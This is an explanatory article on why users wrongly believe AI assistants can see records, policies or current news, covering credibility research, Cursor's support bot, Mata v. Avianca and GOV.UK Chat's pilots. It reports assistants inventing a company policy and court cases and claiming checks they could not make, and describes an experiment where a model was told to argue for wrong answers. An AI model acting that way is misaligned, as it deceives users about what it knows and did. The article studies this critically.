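# False signals of privileged access in AI assistants: branding, interface design, product integration and the law

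## What it means for an assistant to have privileged access

An AI assistant is a program that people converse with in ordinary language. ChatGPT is the best-known example, and others are built into web browsers, shop websites, office software and customer-support inboxes. Some can look up an order or search the web, while others rely only on what a language model learned in training. They look much alike from the outside, and people often assume an assistant has access to records, or to information about events or company decisions, when it does not.

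In April 2025 some customers of Cursor, an AI coding tool, found that the program logged them out whenever they switched devices. When they wrote to customer support, a reply from "Sam" blamed the logouts on a new login policy, as Goldman (2025) reported in *A customer support AI went rogue*. According to eWeek, the email described "one device per subscription as a core security feature". Sam was a bot, and its language model had made the policy up. A cofounder apologised on Reddit and said the company was looking into a bug that logged people out, but by then there were reports of users cancelling their subscriptions.

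It was reasonable to believe that email, which came from the company's own support desk, concerned a matter that only the company could settle, and read like a report of an internal decision. Anyone who took it as one assumed that Sam had privileged access, meaning access to information, or a power to act, that an ordinary outsider lacks. (Philosophers use the same phrase for the special way in which people may know their own minds.) That assumption rested on cues, which are features of a product, such as a logo, a citation or a phrase, from which a user infers what the assistant knows or can do. The cues in Sam's email included a first name and the official-sounding words "core security feature".

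### Why access belongs to the deployment

The model is the trained language model that generates the text. On its own, it can't open a database or check today's date. The deployment is the product people use, which combines the model with instructions, data connections and an interface. "Assistant" is the everyday word for a deployment. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction between the assistant and the underlying model. The maker trains the model, and the deployer offers users an assistant built on it. OpenAI is both maker and deployer of ChatGPT, while a shop that pays to use OpenAI's model on its website is only a deployer.

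A model, however capable, has access only to facts that reach it through training, the system prompt, retrieval, tool calls or the user. Training leaves it with traces of text that existed before a certain date. The system prompt is a set of instructions that the deployer gives the model before the user's first message. Retrieval fetches documents and places them in the model's input so that it can answer from them. A tool call is a request by the model for other software to do something, such as search the web or open a record, and the result is added to the model's input. Users supply facts by typing or uploading them.

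Of these routes, only training stays with the model wherever it is deployed. The others depend on what the deployer has built and which settings are on, so two products can run the same model and differ completely in what they can access. In 2023, for example, OpenAI gave GPT-4 a tool for running Python code, at first only for paying ChatGPT subscribers who switched it on. In the same period, a research project called WildChat offered the public a free chat page that ran on GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5-Turbo. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the code behind the page is public. It sent the model only the conversation so far and a few settings, with no web search, files, code runner or memory of earlier conversations. A user who had seen GPT-4 run a program in ChatGPT would have been wrong to expect the same on WildChat.

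An assistant's access to current information can depend on a single setting. In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, testing Google's Gemini 3, could not get it to accept that the year was 2025, and its replies accused him of trickery. The model's training data stopped at 2024, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* attributes the error to Karpathy having forgotten to turn on the Google Search tool. With search on, the same model confirmed the date and the headlines it had just rejected. Karpathy took a while to spot the problem, even though he is an expert on training such models.

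Most users have less information. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) say the industry rebrands a small number of models for many apps, which hides each model's origin and version. They also watched 20 people use Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's Edge browser. The most common belief was that Copilot is a search engine that runs a query and summarises the results. This is close to true of Copilot, which retrieves pages through Microsoft's Bing, but it would have been false of the WildChat page.

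### Seven kinds of supposed access

Users may wrongly suppose that an assistant has any of the following.

- Sight of its own workings. A traveller asks why the assistant picked one hotel over another and reads the reply as a record of how it chose. That would be true if the process that produced the choice also reliably shaped the explanation, or if the deployment fed the model a log of what it had done.
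- Its maker's plans. A subscriber asks when the next version is coming out and takes the date in the reply for inside knowledge. The maker would have to have put the plan into the training data, the system prompt or a document that the model can retrieve.
- The deployer's records. Cursor's customers asked why they kept losing their logins and got what looked like company policy. The deployer would have to connect the assistant to its actual policies, accounts or fault reports.
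- The user's own data. Someone asks for help with "the spreadsheet on my desktop", or with the plan from last week's chat. The user would have to upload the file or give the deployment permission to open it, and last week's chat would need a memory feature that stores it.
- Current events. A fan asks for last night's score. The deployment would need a live search or news feed, switched on.
- A power to act or report. A tenant describes a gas smell to the landlord's chatbot and assumes that it has alerted someone. There would have to be a tool that sends the alert, and somebody at the other end to receive it.
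- Professional credentials. A patient takes a health app's answer for the advice of a nurse. A licensed nurse would have to write or review the answer, or a licensing body would have to license the software itself.

Current events fit the word "privileged" loosely, since anyone can read the news. They belong on the list because a model without search cannot, and a user who doesn't realise this may take year-old text for a fresh report. Credentials fit poorly for another reason: a data connection can give an assistant medical records, but neither a connection nor a prompt can give it a licence. One participant in the Copilot study had learned from social media to tell ChatGPT to "assume you're an expert" before asking it to read a paper, which may well improve the answer but doesn't change the assistant's qualifications.

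### One question, three deployments

*Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, includes processing refunds among the business uses of AI agents, which are assistants that can act as well as answer. A customer who has returned a coat might ask the assistant on the retailer's website, "Has my refund been approved?" We can imagine three versions of that assistant, all running the same model.

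In the version with no connections, the model receives a system prompt ("You are the friendly assistant of this shop") and the customer's question, but no order number or refund rules. Its training data included a lot of text in which shops answer questions like this one, often with a cheerful yes.

The next version adds retrieval. Software searches the shop's public help pages for "refund" and puts the best passage into the model's input. According to that passage, the shop approves refunds within five working days of receiving the goods. The model can now state the rule correctly, but its input still doesn't include whether the coat has arrived or whether anyone has looked at it.

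The last version has a live link to the order database. The customer has logged in, so the deployment can identify their orders. The model makes a tool call to retrieve the latest order, the database returns "refund approved", and the model puts that result into a sentence.

| Deployment | What reaches the model | What it can know about the refund | Where "Yes, we have approved your refund" would come from |
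|---|---|---|---|
| No connections | System prompt and question | Nothing | The usual wording of such replies |
| Retrieval of public help pages | The same, plus the refund rules | How refunds work in general | A guess that the rules fit this case |
| Live link to the order database | The same as with no connections, plus this order's status | Whether the shop has recorded an approval | The record |

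All three can produce the same sentence, and the customer cannot tell from the wording which version produced it. The help-page version may be the most misleading, because it can add accurate details about timing to the unfounded "yes".

The three versions differ in whether the reply could change if the facts did. If the shop had refused the refund, the tool call in the database version would have returned "refused", and the reply could have changed with it. In the other two versions, the model would have received the same input as before, so it would have been just as likely to answer "yes", even though that answer would have been false. As a working test, an assistant has access to a fact if its deployment contains some route by which a change in that fact could change the answer.

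Even the live link to the shop's database shows only what the shop has recorded, which may lag behind what its staff have decided. The link may also be read-only, in which case the assistant can report an approval but cannot grant one.

### Hallucination, overtrust and the human-like machine

Three other problems often turn up alongside a false belief about access, and it is easy to run them together.

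Hallucination is a fault in the output. The CMA uses the word for results that are "nonsensical or inaccurate". A false belief about access is a user's mistake about where the output came from, and either can occur without the other. If the unconnected shop assistant outputs "yes" and the shop happens to have approved the refund, the answer is accurate, but the customer is still wrong to think that the assistant checked. A user who knows that a model has no search tool may still get an invented date from it.

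In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in a New York federal court, a lawyer named Schwartz relied on court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Schwartz's firm had no account with Westlaw or LexisNexis, the big legal databases, and its cheaper service had limited access to federal cases. Schwartz testified to having assumed that ChatGPT was "like a super search engine". The ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K* quotes another line of the testimony: "ChatGPT is finding that case somewhere." Schwartz reasoned that the case might be unpublished or hard to get hold of. On this account, the firm's failure to find a case proved little, because ChatGPT might have access to cases that the firm didn't. The judge called part of Schwartz's story "highly dubious" and found bad faith, so the testimony illustrates how such a belief would work but doesn't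 prove that Schwartz held it throughout.

Overtrust is broader. It means relying on an assistant more than its accuracy warrants, for whatever reason. One well-studied cause is automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, which requires no belief about access. The US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit later ordered another lawyer to pay $2,500 for filing a brief, drafted largely with AI, without verifying it. Haste could explain that failure by itself. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025) compared how students and employees saw their university's chatbot and ChatGPT. Users trusted the university's version more and perceived fewer hallucinations in it, and the researchers questioned whether a gap of that size was justified. That looks like overtrust, but higher trust does not by itself show that anyone thought the chatbot could see university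 records. Belief in access can also reduce trust, since someone who thinks that an assistant reads their email may refuse to use it at all.

Believing that an assistant has privileged access is different from believing that it is human or has human-like qualities. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) defines anthropomorphism as attributing human-like properties, such as emotions or intentions, to things that are not human. It describes the ELIZA effect, named after an early chatbot, as reading more understanding, empathy or intelligence into a program than its mechanisms justify. People correctly believe that a cash machine can access their balance without thinking it is human, while a human temp on a support line may have no access to the refund system. After the Cursor affair, Cassie Kozyrkov, formerly Google's chief decision scientist,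 criticised the company for not telling users that Sam was a bot. A label would have corrected the belief that Sam was human, but a reader could still have assumed that Cursor's bot had access to the company's policies.

### Two hard cases

An assistant can give a right answer without the access a user supposes it has. Suppose a shop approves 19 refunds in 20. An unconnected assistant that always outputs "yes" will be right 95% of the time without having seen a single order. By the test above it has no access, and customers who think it looked up their order are mistaken even when the answer is right. Something similar happened in *Mata v. Avianca*. Schwartz said he had verified two of the cases ChatGPT supplied on the firm's own research service. The judge found that one of the invented decisions cited several real cases by their correct names and references, though those cases did not contain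 the quoted language or support the points made. A model can reproduce a well-known case name from its training without consulting a case database. A few correct answers are therefore weak evidence of access. They also create a risk, because a user who checks two and finds them sound seems to have less reason to check the third.

In the reverse case, an assistant has access but does not use it. The shop's database link works, but the model generates "yes" without making the tool call. A customer may correctly believe that the assistant can access the order but wrongly believe that it has checked, and only the second belief matters for trusting this answer. The CMA gives a milder example, in which an agent deciding on refunds does not always take the shop's extended returns policy into account. Karpathy's trouble with Gemini 3 was different because the search tool was switched off, so the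 model had no access through it until somebody turned it on.

Unused access is the harder of these to detect. A deployer can truthfully advertise that its assistant connects to customers' orders, and a customer can verify that it does, but the connection doesn't show whether the assistant used it for a given reply. Checking that requires a record of the tool calls, which the deployer may hold and the customer often cannot see.

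### Perceived affordances

In design theory, a perceived affordance is what a user takes a product to be able to do, whether or not it can. The psychologist James Gibson coined "affordance" in 1966 for what an environment offers an animal. A flat rock at knee height affords sitting, whether or not a hiker notices it. Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist, brought the idea into design in a 1988 book on everyday objects, emphasizing what people can readily perceive. A pull handle leads people to pull a door, even if it only opens with a push.

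O'Brien and colleagues define a misconception as a user's wrong belief that a tool has an affordance it lacks, or a user's failure to recognize an important property it does have. Whether an expectation counts as a mistake therefore depends on the product, the date and sometimes the subscription tier. The researchers also caution that their chat logs may not show what a user believed. A prompt asking an assistant without web access to read a web page presupposes that access, but the user may have believed the assistant had it or may just have tried in case it worked.

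Chat interfaces make these mistakes easy. An ordinary refund page has a status button only if the site can show a refund's status. A text box accepts the question either way, and it looks the same in all three versions of the shop's assistant. When the answer disappoints, users may not suspect a missing connection. Participants in the Copilot study often blamed themselves, thinking that a more specific prompt would have got them what they wanted. But however a customer rewords the refund question, the unconnected shop assistant can't access the order.

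## How people judge what a source knows

A customer can't see which databases a shop's AI assistant can reach, so they must judge from outward signs whether to believe it. People face the same problem with a stranger on the phone or a newspaper reporter. Psychologists study this as source credibility, or how believable people judge a source to be.

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, tested how much the name on an article matters. They gave Yale students four short articles on disputed questions, such as whether anyone could yet build a workable atomic submarine. Each article carried a trusted name for some students and a distrusted one for others. The submarine article named as its source either Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the laboratory behind the first atomic bombs, or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. In a survey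 five days earlier, 94% of students had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, against 1% for *Pravda*.

The main results come from 61 students who attended every session. When an article carried a trusted name, opinion moved towards its conclusion in 23.0% of cases, after subtracting the cases in which it moved away. With a distrusted name, the figure was 6.6%. The students were less willing to accept the distrusted articles but learned about as much from them, answering 81.5% of quiz questions on the contents correctly, compared with 84.0% for the trusted articles.

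Students in Hovland and Weiss's study were at first reluctant to accept material from sources they distrusted. Over the next four weeks, they tended to stop connecting what they had read with who had written it, and became more willing to accept the material. Something similar could happen with a made-up refund rule once a customer forgets that it came from a chatbot, though the study tested only printed articles.

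Researchers since then have mostly analysed credibility as expertise plus trustworthiness. *Credibility and Computing Technology* (Tseng and Fogg, 1999) describes an expert source as knowledgeable, experienced and competent, and a trustworthy one as well-intentioned, truthful and unbiased. A source can have all these qualities and still lack access to a particular piece of information, as when a skilled and honest bank clerk doesn't know a customer's balance because he hasn't opened the file. But among people, expertise and access often go together. A student in 1951 could reasonably have thought Oppenheimer knew things about nuclear engineering that no newspaper had printed, and the submarine article produced the widest gap of the four, at 36.0% for Oppenheimer and zero for *Pravda*.

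Only 21% of students trusted a film-gossip columnist, yet the columnist changed students' opinions slightly more than *Fortune* magazine did on whether television would reduce the number of cinemas. Students may have thought a gossip columnist would hear things about the film business. The difference may also have been chance, since each source's result came from only about 30 readings.

### Four kinds of computer credibility

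Tseng and Fogg stress that credibility is a perception, not a property of the product. They divide it into four kinds by where the perception comes from.

- Presumed credibility comes from general assumptions. People assume that friends tell the truth and that car salespeople may not. A customer who assumes that every shop connects its chatbot to its orders has presumed access before typing a word.
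- Reputed credibility comes from third parties, through prizes, professional titles or a magazine's product tests. A good review of an assistant would count, even if the reviewer tested a version with different connections.
- Surface credibility comes from simple inspection, such as a glance at a web page's design or the solid feel of a handheld computer. In a chat window, the layout and a professional tone could have this effect.
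- Experienced credibility comes from first-hand use. Someone who exercises with a heart-rate monitor may find over time that it is accurate. Fogg's book *Persuasive Technology* calls this kind "earned".

Only experienced credibility depends on how the product has performed for the user, and even that reflects the product's accuracy more than its access to information. If a shop approves 19 refunds in 20, an AI assistant with no connection to the shop's systems that always answers "yes" would usually be right, and so would earn a lot of experienced credibility.

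Users also have to notice a feature before it can affect their judgment. In *Prominence-Interpretation Theory*, Fogg describes how people assess a website in two steps. They notice some of its elements, and they interpret what they notice. Applied to assistants, the theory suggests that users could be misled in two ways. A customer may never notice the small print under the text box warning that the assistant can't open orders. Or they may notice the shop's logo and take it as a sign that the assistant can see the shop's records, whereas a web developer would know that the logo is only a picture above a chat box. Fogg called the theory preliminary, and its evidence came from websites.

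Tseng and Fogg report that people are more likely to find a computer credible when they know little about the subject, face an unfamiliar situation or have already failed at the task on their own. Many people who contact customer support fit this description. Tseng and Fogg call it a "gullibility error" when users find a product credible although it isn't, and an "incredulity error" when they reject a computer that could have helped.

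### The machine heuristic

People seldom examine every source carefully. Chaiken (1980) studied how simple rules, or heuristics, such as "experts are usually right", influence persuasion. In 2008 the communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar applied the idea to digital media in the MAIN model, named after four aspects of a technology: modality (text, sound or video), agency (who or what appears to be the source), interactivity and navigability. In this model, each aspect supplies cues that can bring a heuristic to mind without the user deliberating.

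One of these rules is the machine heuristic, the assumption that machines are accurate and impartial. A reader who learns that software picked the day's top stories may conclude that no editor's politics affected the choice. The heuristic concerns how well a machine handles information, but it could also encourage a false belief about access. A customer might think that a computer simply reads out the order record, whereas a human agent might forget to open it or misread it. The heuristic alone does not lead to this belief, because the customer must also assume that the computer has the record.

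When Tseng and Fogg reviewed the research, there was little evidence that people generally defer to computers. Researchers had written of computers' "aura of objectivity" and of users being "in awe" of them, but studies that tested such assumptions directly found that people saw computers as no more credible than human experts, and sometimes as less credible.

### The television experiment

In *The Media Equation* (1996), the Stanford communication researchers Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued that people believe machines because they apply to computers and televisions the social rules they use with one another. In one experiment, people rated a computer's performance more favourably when that computer asked for the rating than when a different one did, as if out of politeness. Reeves and Nass wrote that people respond this way "even though they believe it is not reasonable to do so".

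Nass, Reeves and Glenn Leshner tested whether a label alone could make a television set seem like a specialist, and published the experiment in 1996 as *Technology and Roles: A Tale of Two TVs*. Griffin describes the design in a textbook chapter also called *The Media Equation*. Every participant watched a tape of news stories and a tape of clips from comedies such as *Cheers*. Half watched both tapes on one set labelled "News and Entertainment Television". The other half watched the news on a set labelled "News Television" and the comedies on another labelled "Entertainment Television".

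The tapes were identical, but viewers of the specialist sets rated the news as more interesting, important, informative and disturbing, and the comedies as more relaxing and somewhat funnier. They also rated the picture as clearer and its colour as better. Griffin reports the direction of these differences but not their size, so the account supports the view that labels had a real effect but doesn't show how large it was.

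The Stanford University News Service attributed the result to a social rule: people think less of "jacks of all trades, masters of none". *Switching channels* (Leshner, Reeves and Nass, 1998) found that viewers also rated identical news more highly when they believed it came from a specialist news channel. That is less strange than the television result, because a channel chooses and makes its news, and a specialist might do it better. A television set has no influence on the programmes it shows, as the participants presumably knew. Nass and Moon later grouped the television result with other cases of people applying social rules to machines without thinking, and argued that anthropomorphism could not explain them.

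The finding makes it harder to tell what users believe about assistants. If people rate an assistant labelled "medical" above an identical one with no label, they may think it can consult medical records or journals. Or the label may have influenced their ratings as it did with the televisions, where the effect didn't require any belief about access. Researchers can't tell which from ratings alone. They would have to ask people what they think the assistant can see, or look for requests that make sense only if it has such access.

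Nass also tested whether people think about who is behind a machine. In an experiment that Griffin describes, a computer tutored two groups. The experimenters told one group that they were working with programmers and the other that they were working with a computer. The group told about programmers rated the tutor as less competent and less friendly. Reeves and Nass concluded that people normally treat the nearest thing as the source and make an effort to look past it only when told to. The wording may also have affected the ratings, because the computer called itself "I" in one condition and "this computer" in the other. If the conclusion is right, users of AI assistants normally treat the chat window as the source, even though what the assistant can know depends on connections that the deployer has made out of their sight.

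### Why "I have checked your account" misleads

Tseng and Fogg say that a computer's credibility matters in several situations, including when it reports on work it has done, such as when a spell-checker reports that a document contains no mistakes. "I have checked your account" is such a report. From a human support agent, it is good evidence that the agent has looked, because otherwise the agent would be lying and could get into trouble. A language model without access to any account, like the unconnected shop assistant, can produce the same sentence. Freire and colleagues argue more broadly that language models break the practical link between using language well and having the mental capacities that fluent language indicates in people.

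Bayes' rule shows how much the difference matters. It gives the probability that an assistant has access once a user has read the sentence:

P(access | sentence) = P(access) × P(sentence | access) ÷ P(sentence)

The vertical bar means "given". The bottom term, P(sentence), is the overall chance of seeing the sentence across assistants that have access and those that don't.

Suppose that 40% of company assistants can see the customer's account and that 90% of those produce the sentence. These figures are invented for illustration. The table shows 1,000 assistants, 400 with access and 600 without, under two assumptions about how often those without access produce the sentence.

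| | 2% of assistants without access produce it | 45% of assistants without access produce it |
|---|---|---|
| With access, producing the sentence | 360 | 360 |
| Without access, producing the sentence | 12 | 270 |
| Chance of access, given the sentence | 360 ÷ 372, about 97% | 360 ÷ 630, about 57% |

Connected assistants produce the sentence equally often in both columns, so its value as evidence depends on how often assistants without access produce it. If that rate is 2%, an assistant with access is 45 times as likely to produce the sentence as one without, and the customer's estimate that the assistant has access should rise from 40% to about 97%. If the rate is 45%, an assistant with access is only twice as likely to produce it, and the estimate should rise to 57%. If the rate were 90%, the sentence would carry no information and the estimate should stay at 40%.

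A customer used to human agents might assume something like the left-hand column when the right-hand one is true. That customer would be 97% sure of something that is false 43% of the time. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but the customer has applied to chatbots a rate learned from people.

The result also depends on the share of assistants that can see accounts. If 90% could, the sentence would be right about access 95% of the time, even with the 45% rate, and a customer who trusted it would rarely come to harm. If only 10% could, it would be right 18% of the time. These figures cover only access. An assistant may have a working connection and not use it, so the chance that it checked this account before answering is lower still.

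Some details are much harder to produce without access. Suppose the assistant gives the last four digits of an order number that the customer has not typed, and they match the customer's receipt. An assistant guessing at random would get them right once in 10,000 tries. A match is therefore strong evidence that the deployment can access some information about the order, though perhaps not whether anyone has approved the refund.

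### Does experience correct first impressions?

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments to test whether people learn from use how far to trust an assistant. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text message, and could change their answers afterwards. In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, a language model instructed to argue for an assigned answer whether or not it was true.

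The first four conversations established the adviser's track record. It argued for the correct answer every time with some participants and never with others. Some of the experiments also included a group whose adviser was right half the time. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how often the participant adopted its answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, while others got no feedback.

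| Experiment | Feedback? | Persuaded by adviser that had always been right | Persuaded by adviser that had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fifth question was one they felt unsure of | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2: same, without feedback | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3: fifth question was the one they were most confidently right about | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3: same question, without feedback | No | 38% | 48% |

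Without feedback, a record of four wrong answers out of four made no detectable difference, since the gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. With feedback, people adjusted, but only partly. In the first experiment, 61% still followed an adviser they had seen fail four times, when about 40% would have switched by chance, given how unsure they were. People mostly trusted the adviser from the start and lost trust only when they saw it make mistakes. Jones and colleagues had expected them to be wary at first and then come to trust a good adviser.

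In the second experiment, people without feedback resisted false arguments more than true ones in the early conversations, which were about questions they felt sure of. Afterwards they rated the always-wrong adviser as mistaken more often than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale). But when the subject changed to something they were less sure of, they followed the always-wrong adviser as readily as the always-right one.

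These advisers were told to persuade, unlike ordinary assistants, and most participants were psychology students who had five short conversations. Months of use might teach people more. On the other hand, participants were warned in their instructions that the adviser might not always be correct, which should have made them more careful.

Users probably get worse feedback about an assistant's access than about its accuracy. A customer told that a refund has gone through will find out within days whether the money arrives, but not whether the assistant looked anything up or, if the answer was wrong, why. Even the participants who got feedback were poor at working out why an adviser had failed. In the first experiment, someone had told the always-wrong adviser to mislead participants, but they thought it about as likely that the adviser had made honest errors.

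### When a "human" label earns more trust

In their fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues recruited adults online and compared a newer model, GPT-5, with human advisers, giving feedback throughout. Participants ended up agreeing with the model in 83% of conversations and with the human advisers in 65%. A perfect record also helped the model more than it helped the human advisers. In the final conversation, the model persuaded 90% of participants if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. Human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

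The experiment can't establish that participants were deferring to machines, although the result looks that way. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their adviser was a human or a model, but most of those talking to the model guessed correctly. The model's messages were about four times as long as the human ones, and the human advisers often knew little about the question, so participants may have been responding to better arguments.

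In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) showed 505 people in the United States the same 32 comments on news stories, varying only the label. Half the comments contained a logical fallacy. One, for example, argued that fear of snakes had long saved lives in Nepal and that people should therefore stick to the tradition. Each participant saw either one label on every comment or no label, and rated how logical each comment was on a five-point scale.

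| Label | Average rating of comments with fallacies |
|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| No label | 2.40 |

Nahar and colleagues showed participants comments written by people using AI assistance, but varied the label saying who had written them. Participants rated logically sound comments about the same under every label. They judged fallacious comments much more leniently when they thought a human had written them, alone or with AI help, and reported more trust in the commenter. They also finished about three minutes sooner, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of less careful thought.

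The AI label left ratings close to those for unlabelled comments, while the human labels raised them. This counts against a broad version of the machine heuristic, in which people defer to machines as a general rule. But everything needed to spot a fallacy was on the screen, so no writer, human or machine, had privileged access to anything relevant. Nahar and colleagues note that in earlier studies people often rated writing and news lower when AI was involved, but sometimes preferred AI's help with decisions when they thought it more capable. A customer may well expect a computer to be better than a person at checking a record, such as whether a refund has gone through. Sam, Cursor's support bot, could have gained trust both from its human first name and from its place in a support system, where customers expect a company to keep its records.

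## Brand names, official status and expert titles

The email about Cursor's login policy came under Cursor's own name. A company's name is usually good evidence of who runs a service. It is weaker evidence that the service works, although an organisation with a reputation to lose has some reason to test what it puts its name on. Users may read more into a logo, concluding that the organisation has checked the answers or that the assistant can draw on information only the organisation has.

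These beliefs are not all true of GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant in the British government's app that answers questions about tax, benefits and other services. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains how it works. For each question, the assistant retrieves passages from GOV.UK's published guidance, and a model uses them to write an answer. Software screens the answer before the user sees it, and staff analyse conversation logs afterwards.

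| What a user might conclude from the government's logo | Is it true of GOV.UK Chat? |
|---|---|
| The government runs the assistant | Yes |
| The answers draw on official guidance | Yes |
| Somebody has checked this answer | No, only software has |
| The assistant can open my tax or benefit record | No |
| The assistant knows about decisions the government hasn't published | No |

The answers draw on official guidance but can be less reliable than it, because the software may fetch the wrong page and the model may garble or omit a condition. An answer can also follow one page faithfully but miss an exception on another, so the engineers measure whether it sticks to the retrieved text separately from whether it is accurate and complete.

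### What GOV.UK Chat's users believed

The team built its first prototype in July 2023 using OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which later models have long since overtaken. It later invited 1,000 people to a private pilot, and the Government Digital Service published the results in *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024). Of the 157 people whose survey responses the team analysed, nearly 70% found the tool's answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied. The answers were not accurate enough for a government site, and a few presented invented information as fact. Even so, some users underestimated or dismissed the risk of error because of "the credibility and duty of care associated with the GOV.UK brand". The post doesn't give the number of these users or explain how the team established that the brand was the reason.

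By November 2024 the team could be more specific. The Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) lists three things that some users believed:

- an answer would be wrong only if they had made a mistake in asking
- an answer could not be wrong, because the information came from GOV.UK
- they would be able to spot any inaccuracies.

Only the belief about GOV.UK concerns the brand, but the other two make users less likely to question it. Users who blame their own wording for a bad answer, as participants in the Copilot study often did, have no reason to doubt the source. Users who expect to notice mistakes have little reason to check the answer against the official page.

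The team also tested deliberately provocative designs, some with different logos, and found that users took the GOV.UK crown as a sign that the tool was trustworthy. The crown correctly identified the service as official, but some users overestimated its accuracy for that reason.

The designers responded by making the assistant look different from the rest of GOV.UK. They gave it an avatar and an emoji in the welcome message, and described it as "experimental". They had already tried a short warning on the start page and then a separate page of warnings, and neither had worked well enough. Now the warnings appeared one at a time as chat messages, and users had to click "I understand" or "tell me more". The designers used these messages to explain that any generative AI model can present false information confidently.

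After these changes, just under 80% of research participants understood that GOV.UK Chat could contain inaccurate information. The team called this much higher than before, but it had worded the earlier question differently, and the post gives neither the earlier figure nor the number of participants. This makes it hard to tell how much the redesign helped. The look and the warnings also changed together, so their separate effects are unclear.

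### From pilot to launch

The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (March 2026) reported on two later pilots. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on the web. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in a test version of the GOV.UK app over four weeks. Accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest measurement to 90%, and the assistant answered 88% of the questions within its scope. Assessors counted an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards for published content, and many of the answers that failed were partly correct.

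In the app survey, 73% of users found the assistant useful and 64% were satisfied. With only 45 responses, the 73% figure has a margin of error of about 13 points.

Some people in the pilots wanted to speak to an adviser who could see their personal information, which the service didn't offer. This is the closest the published research comes to the question of access to records, but it doesn't show whether these users expected the assistant to know about their case or realised that it didn't and wanted someone who did.

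The team released the assistant to app users without publicity on 26 March 2026 and launched it officially on 14 May. The Government Digital Service reported in *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) that by then more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, and that performance matched the recent pilot. If all those questions were within scope, an answer rate of 88% and an accuracy of 90% would mean about 1,300 answers that fell short in some way. The potential audience was much bigger. Trendall (2026) reported in *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* that the app had 563,000 registered users in launch week.

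One reader commented on the launch announcement with passport and visa application details, which the site has blanked out, and asked the team to check the application. The reader assumed that whoever answers under a government name has access to government records. People run the blog, so the comment is not direct evidence about AI.

The Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (August 2026) describes how the team adapted the assistant for phones. The aim had changed since 2024. The assistant should now be "distinct but not different", and sit recognisably within the GOV.UK brand. The designers removed the avatar from the messages to save space and cut three introductory messages to one. Three screens before the first chat now cover what the assistant is for, the need to check its answers and the use of conversation data. Users said the assistant felt more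 capable than they had expected of a government chatbot, and the designers wanted to avoid overstating what it could do.

The August post gives no new figure for how many users understood the risk of error. The result of just under 80% came from a version that looked less like GOV.UK and spread its warnings over more messages, so it may not hold for the app.

### Outside tests of the launched service

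In May 2026, the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which campaigns for taxpayers who can't afford advice, tested the assistant on common tax questions. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) praises the assistant's reply to someone who had received £5,000 in bank interest and asked about a tax return. But when the testers asked about giving a house to a sister, it replied that no capital gains tax would arise. Tax law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so tax may be due.

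Another tester asked, in effect, whether a person with a £33,000 pension would have to repay the winter fuel payment, a heating subsidy. The answer began with a confident "No". That would be right if the pension were the person's only income, but the £35,000 limit applies to total taxable income. The reply then suggested checking the threshold, but anyone who read only the first line would miss that advice. LITRG found lower accuracy than the official figure of 90%, though on a much smaller set of questions, all about tax.

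Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) adds that the assistant's sources do not include HMRC's manuals, which contain the tax authority's detailed guidance for its staff. A taxpayer would therefore be wrong to assume that the government's assistant has inside knowledge of how HMRC would treat a case. It may have less information than an accountant, who, like anyone else, can read most of the manuals online.

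The consumer group Which? also got mixed results from the assistant. It repeatedly refused to say how to reduce inheritance tax. It correctly explained that the first £1,000 of rent is tax-free, but didn't mention that landlords must choose between this allowance and deducting their actual expenses. An accurate but incomplete answer under a government logo doesn't show users that they need to look elsewhere, as a refusal does, and those who rely on it remain responsible for their own tax.

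### An experiment on government pages

The research on GOV.UK Chat had no comparison group. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a company that applies behavioural science to public policy, included one in an experiment it ran with the innovation charity Nesta and published in early 2024. BIT asked just over 5,000 UK adults to use government web pages to answer questions about a rent dispute and about constipation in a child. A control group saw the ordinary pages. Four other groups saw the same pages with a chatbot that used an OpenAI model and had instructions to answer from the page. Two of the chatbots appeared in the corner of the screen, one of them with a cartoon character called Arthur. The other two filled the top of the page, and one of these opened with a message about how it worked and the limits of AI advice.

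Among people with a chatbot on the page, 63% trusted AI in general, compared with 56% of the control group. The difference appeared whether or not people used the chatbot, and on average only 40% did, so good answers can't fully explain it. BIT suggested that people might expect AI to make their lives easier, or that a trusted government website might make an AI tool on it seem more credible.

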